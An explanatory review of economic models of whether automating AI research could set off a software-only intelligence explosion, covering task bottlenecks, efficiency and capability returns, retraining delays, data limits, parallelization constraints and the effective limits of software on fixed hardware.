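The returns condition applies once AI can do everything human researchers do. Until then, people have to do the remaining tasks, and the faster AI does its share, the more those tasks limit the overall pace of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that activities in which productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of an economy's costs. If AI could write and run code almost instantly but people still had to decide which ideas were worth testing, research would go about as fast as people could decide.

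Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of "taste" as one reason why AI might help with only part of the research process. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the effect of partial automation on the whole economy, including the production of ideas. In the model, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because "weak links" limit total output. These are the tasks left to slowly improving human labour, while machines improve quickly and do most of the tasks.

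### Many novices and one outstanding researcher

The growth law behind most estimates of r does not account for weak links, because it treats research labour as a single quantity. Under this law, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to running millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

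Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Compute here means the chips that run AI researchers. The number of chips and the number of human researchers both stay fixed.

Under these definitions, which differ from everyday usage, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task. Tadepalli finds that assumption more palatable for one task than for research as a whole. But if choosing a research direction is a single task, a thousand poor choices can still add up to a brilliant one in the model, so it reduces the problem of the novices but doesn't eliminate it.

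### Two ceilings on research

However much AI labour a company has, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on its research:

highest research input = human labour × (1 / human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, rather than between labour and compute. The table shows the ceiling on research input as a multiple of the original, first if tasks cannot replace one another at all and then at Tadepalli's central value of σ.

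| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human attention as before. This shift alone accounts for the tenfold ceiling. The higher figure comes from assuming that abundant AI work on the other tasks can partly make up for the limited human work on these.

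Research input can also never exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI together. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AIs that do the work of another 1,000. Once AI can do half of the tasks, the company's research input equals that of 2,000 people. If AI then learns to do the other half, research input stays the same, because the same chips have to cover twice as many tasks.

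### Why both conditions must hold

In this model, a software-only singularity requires both ceilings to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research, much like r. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Both must be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

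If efficiency improves fast enough but the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, AI labour becomes abundant while people remain the bottleneck on those tasks. This is the Baumol effect, and progress eventually slows to the pace that the human researchers can support.

If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI takes over more and more tasks while the AI workforce hardly grows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. In the growth theory behind the model, a population of constant size cannot sustain exponential progress when ideas get harder to find, and neither can a fixed supply of automated researchers.

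In Tadepalli's model, there are always some research tasks that only humans can do, but progress can accelerate without limit as long as their share keeps shrinking quickly. The model's conditions depend on the speed of automation, which researchers can try to measure now, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins at full automation.

### From task lengths to a rate of automation

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the rate of automation from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from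 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster rate.

The method turns this into a share of tasks by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. If 30% of researchers' working hours go to tasks of under four hours, an AI with a four-hour horizon can do 30% of the research. The gain from a longer horizon then depends on how working hours are spread across task lengths.

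Tadepalli assumes that the spread has a "Pareto tail" above a certain length. In a Pareto tail, each doubling of task length cuts the share of hours in still longer tasks by the same proportion. An exponent, k, sets that proportion, and the central estimate of k is 1.31:

share remaining after one doubling = 2^(−1.31) ≈ 40%

In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people started with half of all research, they would be left with 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three. Assuming a constant proportion lets Tadepalli estimate the rate of automation without knowing how much research AI can do today, but it also rules out the possibility that the last tasks are unusually hard to automate.

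Longer horizons are partly the result of larger training runs, which would stop growing on fixed hardware, so the calculation credits software with only 46% of the trend. Written as continuous yearly growth rates, it runs:

shrinkage of the human-only share = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16

capability returns = 1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon (roughly sevenfold a year), and the 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold a year). At these rates, software alone would cut the human-only share by more than two-thirds each year.

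There is little evidence for the fitted tail, which begins at four hours. Tadepalli had measured human times for 96 of METR's tasks. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, far less than research projects that last months. Starting the tail at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also could not replace one another at all, returns would be about 0.5.

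A task's length is also only part of what makes it hard for AI. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little need for outside context, and much of research has none of these features. AI could learn to do many week-long programming jobs before it can make some short decisions that take people years of experience to make well.

Anthropic's totals allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues cite a rise in AI's share from 1% to 26% over five months, which means the human share fell from 99% to 74%, a continuous rate of about 0.7 a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of 2.5 a year before subtracting the contribution of larger training runs. Replacing 2.5 with 0.7 in the formula gives capability returns of 0.96, just under the threshold. Five months at one company is limited evidence, and the Pareto tail describes long tasks, while AI at Anthropic may still have been taking over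 short ones. Even so, the comparison makes a capability return of 3.45 seem less certain.

### Efficiency is closer to the threshold

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four measurements of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Half the weight goes to the compute needed to run a model, and the other half to three measurements of training efficiency. The average is 0.92 as a continuous rate, or about 2.5-fold a year:

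efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. The implied value of r is within the range of other estimates.

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing six inputs at random from their ranges and checking whether the two conditions held.

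| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, and Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the 49% figure.

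Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws and "not the probability" of a software-only singularity. The ranges are meant to span the published evidence, and they don't reflect anyone's judgment of how likely each value is. For example, the simulation treats every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely, although nobody has estimated this elasticity for AI research. The baseline of 0.61 comes from an economic model by Epoch AI, and the bottom of the range draws on Whitfill and Wu's estimates for a different pair of inputs.

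Small choices can also move the result across the threshold. One of the four efficiency measurements is only 0.09 a year, because it excludes every improvement whose benefit grows with scale. Giving its weight to the other two training measurements would raise efficiency returns to about 1.24. Counting growth in compute for experiments as part of research input, as one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations does, would instead lower them to 0.8. Both choices are defensible, so anyone estimating a probability would have to decide how much credence to give each.

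### Which measurement would help most

Tadepalli also calculates how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if researchers learned the true value of each input. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%. Learning all five of the other inputs together would remove only 24%, and the rest of the uncertainty depends on how efficiency combines with them. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

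By contrast, learning the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because capability is seldom the tighter constraint. In this model, a time horizon that doubles every three months instead of every four hardly changes whether acceleration can last, but a modest revision to the cost of running AI at a given level of performance could change that completely.

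This ranking applies in the long run but may differ at first. Suppose a company's chips can run AI labour worth 1,000 times that of its human researchers, close to the increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's formula implies that until AI can do about 94% of tasks, the tasks only humans can do hold research back more than a shortage of AI labour does. During that time, rapid gains in capability could make progress accelerate even with efficiency returns below 1.

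The simulation doesn't count such a period as a success, since Tadepalli's definition requires acceleration that never stops. A temporary software-only singularity could therefore have occurred in some of the 37% of draws in which only the capability condition held. The model sets no limit on how good software can get, so it can't be used to estimate how long any acceleration would last.

### What the model leaves out

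The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a company in it never has to choose between running more researchers and giving them more chips to test their ideas. It also leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of training compute could stop the feedback loop. If large experiments are essential, a third condition would have to hold, and fewer than 49% of draws could meet all three.

The model's other omissions could make its result too pessimistic. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task. The efficiency data would largely miss the gain, because they track the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, not the value of exceeding human ability. The model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which Kokotajlo thinks is possible. It also cannot describe full automation, and Tadepalli notes that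 some experts expect AI research to be almost fully automated within a few years.

The growth rates also come from different periods. The figure for research staff mostly covers the time since late 2022, while the most heavily weighted measurement in the efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Efficiency returns are only 7% above the threshold, so this mismatch could determine whether they come out above or below it.

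### Explosive growth before full automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also find that growth can become explosive while people still do some of the work, but they study the whole economy. Better AI speeds up research on software, on chips and in other sectors, and discoveries in each sector help research in the others. Higher output also pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

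If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13%. Automating 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

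The 13% figure depends on leaving out bottlenecks, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so enough AI work can always make up for slow human work. With bottlenecks, each addition to the AI workforce raises output by less than the one before, which they call "endogenous dampening", and the growth that AI started gradually fades.

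The 13% threshold therefore doesn't apply to a software-only singularity, where hardware is fixed, so extra output cannot buy more chips and progress in chip design doesn't help. Anthropic's 26% is already twice as high, but it covers one activity at one company, while the threshold applies to every sector of the economy. Davidson and colleagues also point out that even above the threshold, output could take many decades to diverge if the feedback loops were only just strong enough.

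The paper's position on bottlenecks is closer to Tadepalli's. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth can continue despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that automation will continue but expect weak links to keep the acceleration slow, so the disagreement is largely about how fast the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks and how much those tasks limit the rest. Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

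Tadepalli's capability condition would fail if even a small share of research tasks always needed people. If that share were 1%, the ceiling on research would eventually stop rising and progress would slow. Before that, with enough AI labour to reach the ceiling, research input could grow 100-fold if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, or about 130,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.61.

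## Training time, data and work that must be done in sequence

Even if AI can do every research task, some of the work takes time no matter how many AIs a company runs. The company has to train a new model before the model can help with research, give it data to learn from, and finish some experiments before designing the next ones. These delays could prevent progress from accelerating, slow the acceleration, or end it early.

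### Spending software gains on shorter training runs

The growth law assumes that a better algorithm improves the AI workforce at once. But many improvements take effect only when the company trains a new model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If software doubled every few days, the AI researchers would be running on software many doublings behind their latest discoveries by the time a training run finished.

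A company can avoid this by using part of its software gains to shorten training. If it finds a training method that is twice as efficient, it would normally train a more capable model in the same time. It could instead train a model only as capable as the old method would have produced, using half the compute. That would take half as long on the same chips if the work still divides well among them.

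Davidson and Houlden of Forethought build this choice into a variant of their model. They assume that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve. If the pace used to double after every N doublings of software, it now doubles after every N + 1, because one doubling goes into shortening the run. In terms of the growth law,

N = 1 / (p(1 − 1/r))

Their rough median for N, in scenarios where progress accelerates, is 5. Each doubling of software then takes 87% as long as the previous one without retraining and 89% as long with it, so retraining makes the whole acceleration take about 20% longer. Retraining delays more explosive scenarios proportionally more. If N is 1, retraining raises it to 2, and the acceleration takes about 70% longer. At their central r of 1.2, N is 20, and raising it to 21 barely lengthens the acceleration.

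Under this rule, retraining can't stop progress from accelerating, because N + 1 is finite whenever N is. Retraining also doesn't change the level of software at which r falls to 1, so the acceleration covers the same number of orders of magnitude. The company also keeps the gains it put into faster training, since it can go back to longer training runs once progress slows. In the simulation, the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without. For at least ten years of progress in one year, the chances are 19% and 17%. These differences are too small to suggest that retraining helps.

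### If automation arrives suddenly

The delay is much longer if a company automates its research before it has shortened its training runs. Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), models a company that has just spent 100 days training an AI able to do all its research. The company then uses half its compute to look for better algorithms and half to keep retraining the AI. In the comparison case, all the compute goes into research and better algorithms take effect immediately.

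The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in the equations. Davidson uses that point as a stand-in for the end of the explosion. The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
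| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining takes so long to become worthwhile because the new training has to outweigh 100 days of old training. After 60 days the algorithms are four times as efficient, but the AI's total effective training compute has risen only 1.6-fold. The assumption that retraining takes half the compute away from research also adds to the delay.

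Davidson expects the smaller delay if automation is gradual, because companies would shorten their training runs as progress sped up. The share of research that AI does at Anthropic has risen gradually, as this scenario assumes. But leading training runs still take months, so companies haven't yet shortened them much.

An existing model can be improved without a new training run, for example by writing better prompts or by storing its numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. These gains could keep the feedback loop going between training runs, and Davidson thinks they might even allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. Chan and colleagues say that repeatedly improving the same model might be a workaround, but that it is unclear how far this can go.

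### How short can each round get?

The N + 1 rule lets training runs halve in length repeatedly. Ord considers what happens if they can't, focusing on the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one feedback loop, from one AI to the improved AI that does the next round of research.

Generation time is the length of one round of improvement, while doubling time also depends on how much each round achieves. A one-second round that doubles the AI's ability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. For growth to reach infinity by some date, though, the rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite. If the first takes a year and each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, their total length grows without limit and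 growth never reaches infinity, however much each round achieves.

An AI can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but a better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the very short improvement loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold might get somewhat better, but he thinks it is very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same.

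He therefore finds it particularly likely that there is a minimum generation time. For example, if each round doubles the AI's ability and rounds shorten from twelve months to one, ability at first doubles each year and eventually grows 4,096-fold a year. Progress accelerates as the rounds shorten. Once they stop shortening, growth stays at that rate until the AI approaches some other limit. Progress could keep accelerating after that point only if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the one before.

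So a minimum generation time would probably shorten the acceleration without preventing it. It might have little effect on the total gain, because software could keep improving at top speed after the acceleration ended.

Past returns to research can't show how short generation times can get. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth law. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and reinforcement learning.

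### When human-made data runs out

Models learn from examples and from practice, and a company with a million AI researchers could be short of both. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to an AI that is already better than they are at the task.

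In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own training data by attempting a problem many times, having a program check the answers, and learning from the attempts that worked. The news outlet Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this to a video game that an AI can play billions of times, and gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. This method doesn't work in biology when the answer depends on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, or in the many other jobs where nobody can write a program that recognises good work.

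Some AI research gives quick feedback and some doesn't. An agent can change a piece of training code, run it, and see within minutes or hours whether it is faster. It takes far longer to find out whether a research direction was worth a year's work. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson points out that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research. That would postpone the start of a software-only singularity, but it wouldn't determine whether progress accelerated once the research was automated.

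He doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem once the feedback loop is running. Better software needs less compute and less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Davidson worries more about the quality of the data. Companies now improve their data largely by collecting what people already know. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from, and other firms turn existing software into training exercises. This stops working at what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling". Above it, an AI has to make better examples than any it has seen. It can, for instance, think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result, though this uses scarce compute. It can also set itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

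New ideas create a further problem, which Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs involving it. If AI researchers invent something equally important, there will be no such material to train on, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. An AI that matches people at today's methods could therefore fall behind them at methods it invented itself. The company could have its AIs write the missing material, or develop models that learn more from less data, but either would take time and compute.

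Davidson argues that neither delay would stop progress from accelerating, because even if every step took 50% longer, each would still be quicker than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

This conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same from step to step. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 4% with each doubling would turn acceleration into slowdown. With r at 2.5, the handicap would have to grow by about 13% per doubling to do that. The handicap might well grow if good problems get harder to invent and check as AI improves. Davidson also grants that much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may be better data. If so, some of the past gains behind estimates of r came from a supply of human expertise that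 AI will eventually use up. But he notes that data in many areas is already close to the human-quality ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

One argument that AI could become far more efficient than the human brain rests on extrapolating from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. By that estimate, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, Davidson's colleague, said in Forethought's November podcast that he doubts the estimate. Such a gain would save compute by using vastly more data, so it doesn't fit Davidson's argument that software progress needs no extra data.

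Even if AI research accelerates, other abilities may lag. Ord points out that an AI with unlimited effective compute might still do badly at tasks where its output can't be cleanly rated. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer between domains much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. He expects AI researchers to discover methods that let an AI learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from over 300 years of experience.

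That argument is about how fast AI could spread through the economy after a software explosion, and it assumes employers agree to share their data. It also means the explosion itself could be narrow, with AI improving very quickly at research it can check on a computer and much more slowly at everything else.

### Work that a larger workforce cannot speed up

Adding researchers speeds up research only if they can do different useful things at the same time. The growth law includes some duplication through λ, but doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. With Davidson and Houlden's values, a trillionfold larger workforce using today's tools would make software progress about 4,000 times as fast, and software would double every half-hour.

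The economist Phil Trammell finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*).

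He proposes that research also needs "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. The useful amount of research is then whichever is smaller:

effective research input = min(raw research input, amount that can usefully work in parallel)

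Trammell thinks raw input has usually been the smaller of the two. Historical data would then show how progress responds to more researchers when there is room for them, but provide little evidence about what happens when there isn't. This is a serious problem because the extrapolation is so large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation would take about 160 years. Even at the recent growth rate of research staff in leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, it would take eight years. Gradual growth gave people time to develop better ways of working together, but a sudden jump would leave almost none.

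The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the AI workforce, the usual returns condition still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to establish that an explosion would occur on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

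The limit could also tighten gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the idea that a fast-growing AI workforce might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later researchers with work harder to divide. In the growth law, λ would then fall as the workforce grew. If it fell from Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, r would fall from 1.2 to 1, and the acceleration would end.

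AI researchers can't avoid working in sequence by testing every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a store of all the possible models. Researchers have to search selectively, so they need earlier results to decide what to try next. Each experiment also contains computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A software-only singularity would have to rely instead on algorithms that need fewer steps.

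Coordination looks easier to improve. New copies of an AI can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. He also lists advantages that don't depend on the number of researchers. AIs may develop better research judgement, and they presumably won't leave to found rival companies. They are too alike at present, but developers could eventually make them think more differently from one another than people do. To illustrate why this matters, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

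Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be divided up. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The experiment would have to separate the effect of duplication from that of the problem getting harder as the agents made progress.

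## How far AI software can improve on fixed hardware

Even if nothing delays AI researchers, their hardware limits how much they can improve the software. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought point out that no program will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. They call the best performance any software could get from a given amount of compute its "effective limits". Eth and Davidson argue that such limits must exist because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs.

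Software alone can improve AI only by the distance between the first AI that can do all AI research and these limits. If software could improve only tenfold from that point, a software-only singularity would last at most one order of magnitude, however high r was at the start. In practice the acceleration would end before software reached the limits, because r falls as software approaches them. A distant limit doesn't make a large gain likely, because a shortage of compute for experiments could end the acceleration much sooner.

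Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two parts, first to the efficiency of human learning and then from human learning to the limits:

(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

The figures refer to training efficiency and correspond to 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year. With their conversion of two orders of magnitude in worker equivalents for each one in training efficiency, the range would be 12 to 32 orders of magnitude.

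### Catching up with human learning

The first part compares the computation needed to train an AI researcher with the computation a person's brain performs while learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Davidson and Houlden assume that a company will use 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI that can fully automate research, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could use by the end of the decade. The AI would need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job, so its training could become four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. Because both inputs are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

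The calculation also assumes that each operation is as useful in the AI as in the brain. This matches their definition of full automation. If the company ran its AIs on as much compute as it used for training, about 10²¹ operations a second, it could run the equivalent of a million people, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 human researchers. That is close to the 900-fold increase in labour that they stipulate.

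Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs. Greenblatt estimates perhaps 10¹⁴ per second, which would lower the estimate for a lifetime of learning to 10²³ operations and widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to five.

The calculation excludes evolution's long search for the brain's design. This is reasonable, because that search corresponds to the research that finds a learning algorithm, not the training run that uses it. But the brain is then evidence only that very efficient learning is possible, not evidence of how much research it would take to find an algorithm that good.

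### Improving on the brain

For the second part, Davidson and Houlden list ways software could learn more efficiently than a person does. The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each range.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 | Scaling law for language models |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | Hours people spend studying |
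| Better-quality data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | Guess |
| All together | | about 4–14 | |

The lower figure for relevance comes from comparing study hours. A person can average at most eight hours of focused study a day, while an AI could study for 24. The true factor is probably higher, because an expert in machine learning has also spent years learning poetry, history and other unrelated subjects. As for quality, people learn much faster from material organised by an outstanding teacher, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

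It is hard to estimate how much the brain's physical constraints limit it. Its signals travel slowly between distant regions. It can't reuse the same connection strengths in different parts of the network, a technique Transformers depend on, and each synapse changes only in response to what happens nearby. AI training has none of these restrictions, but it has others, such as how quickly chips can fetch data from memory. The brain's hardware and software also evolved together, whereas AI researchers working with fixed chips could change only the software.

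The estimate for human variation is based on the assumption that combining the best mutations found in different people, and then making more changes of the same kind, could raise intelligence by over 100 IQ points. By a rough calculation, doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning has the same effect as adding about 30 IQ points, so adding 100 points would be equivalent to using ten times as much computation. IQ tests can't measure anyone that far above the average, so the top of this range is an extrapolation too.

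Evolution is also a blind search that gets stuck with poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. The human genome holds only about 10⁹ bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be. AI could write much longer algorithms or build knowledge in directly. Finally, AIs could share their internal states instead of putting everything into words.

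Adding the upper figures gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut this to 10, partly because 14 "seems extremely high" and partly because they may have counted some gains more than once.

The items on this list clearly overlap. An AI that studies only relevant, well-organised material needs less data, so its data shortage is smaller. People differ in ability partly because their brains learn in different ways, so the brains of the most able people are already examples of better learning algorithms. Coordination might not belong on the list, since it raises what a team can do more than it raises what each member learns from a given amount of training.

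Davidson and Houlden correct for double counting by lowering only the top of the range, but the same overlaps also inflate the bottom. If the three data items are really one, and so are the three about the brain's design, then keeping the largest item from each group, along with coordination, gives 2 to 8 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 4 to 10. The total distance would then be 4 to 14 orders of magnitude.

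### The Chinchilla argument

More than a third of the 14 orders of magnitude comes from one argument about data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a language model uses its training compute best when it learns from about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters. If the brain takes in one data point a second, it has only 10⁹ after 30 years, about two million times too few by the Chinchilla rule.

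On this view, a much smaller network trained on more data could perform as well as a brain using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. With the constants from the original Chinchilla study, the formula behind the rule gives a reduction of about 4.7 orders of magnitude. A network with roughly 250 million parameters, trained on 8 billion data points, would then match the brain's performance.

But one data point a second is an arbitrary count for a creature that can see and hear. At 100 a second, the formula's saving falls to about three orders of magnitude, and at 10,000 a second to about one and a half. The table's range of one to five orders of magnitude covers the savings at all three rates.

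A larger problem is that the formula describes how Transformers learn from text and may not apply to brains at all. Tillman doubted this extrapolation to a honeybee-sized ideal brain in Forethought's November podcast. One reason for doubt is that people may learn from so little experience because their brains are so large, in which case a honeybee-sized network couldn't make up for its size with more data.

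Davidson and Houlden concede that the best balance for the brain's architecture might be completely different. They still find it very plausible that brains get too little data, because no animal lives long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. Short lifespans might explain why brains evolved to learn from too little data, but they don't determine how much computation more data would save. If this item is counted as zero, the list totals three to nine orders of magnitude, before any reduction for double counting.

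### More capable AI or cheaper AI

An improvement in training efficiency can provide the same ability with less compute or more ability with the same compute. At the top of their range, 16 orders of magnitude, Davidson and Houlden mean that a training run of 10²⁸ operations could produce an AI as capable as today's methods would produce with up to 10⁴⁴. They don't believe the compute needed to train a human-level AI researcher could fall by the same factor, from 10²⁸ operations to 10¹², which a good phone performs in about a second. They think the limits on reducing compute could be much closer.

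However, their brain comparison and Chinchilla argument both estimate how much less computation could produce a human-level researcher. Counting those savings towards greater ability assumes that a method which saves a factor of 10,000 at the human level is worth at least as much well above it. It might be worth more if larger runs benefit more from the method, or less if, for example, nobody can supply data that would teach an AI to be that good.

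The historical record has the same weakness, because no measured gain comes near 6 orders of magnitude, let alone 16. The computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no measured gain over any period that is much larger. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but that figure is an extrapolated estimate and comes to only 4.3 orders of magnitude.

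Lukas Finnveden, a reader of the paper, objected that the GPT-2 figure measures how much less compute is now needed to match GPT-2's performance, and that this kind of improvement has the closest limits. Davidson agreed that this weakened his case against a high upper bound. He knew of no data on how much better a model trained today with GPT-2's or GPT-3's compute would be, though he thought someone could in principle collect it.

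### How wide the range should be

The simulation assigns equal probability to every distance between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude and rules out anything outside that range. Davidson and Houlden allow 3 to 30 times for better learning algorithms. Another reader asked why the gain could not be 300 times, or three million. Known physical limits barely constrain how large it could be.

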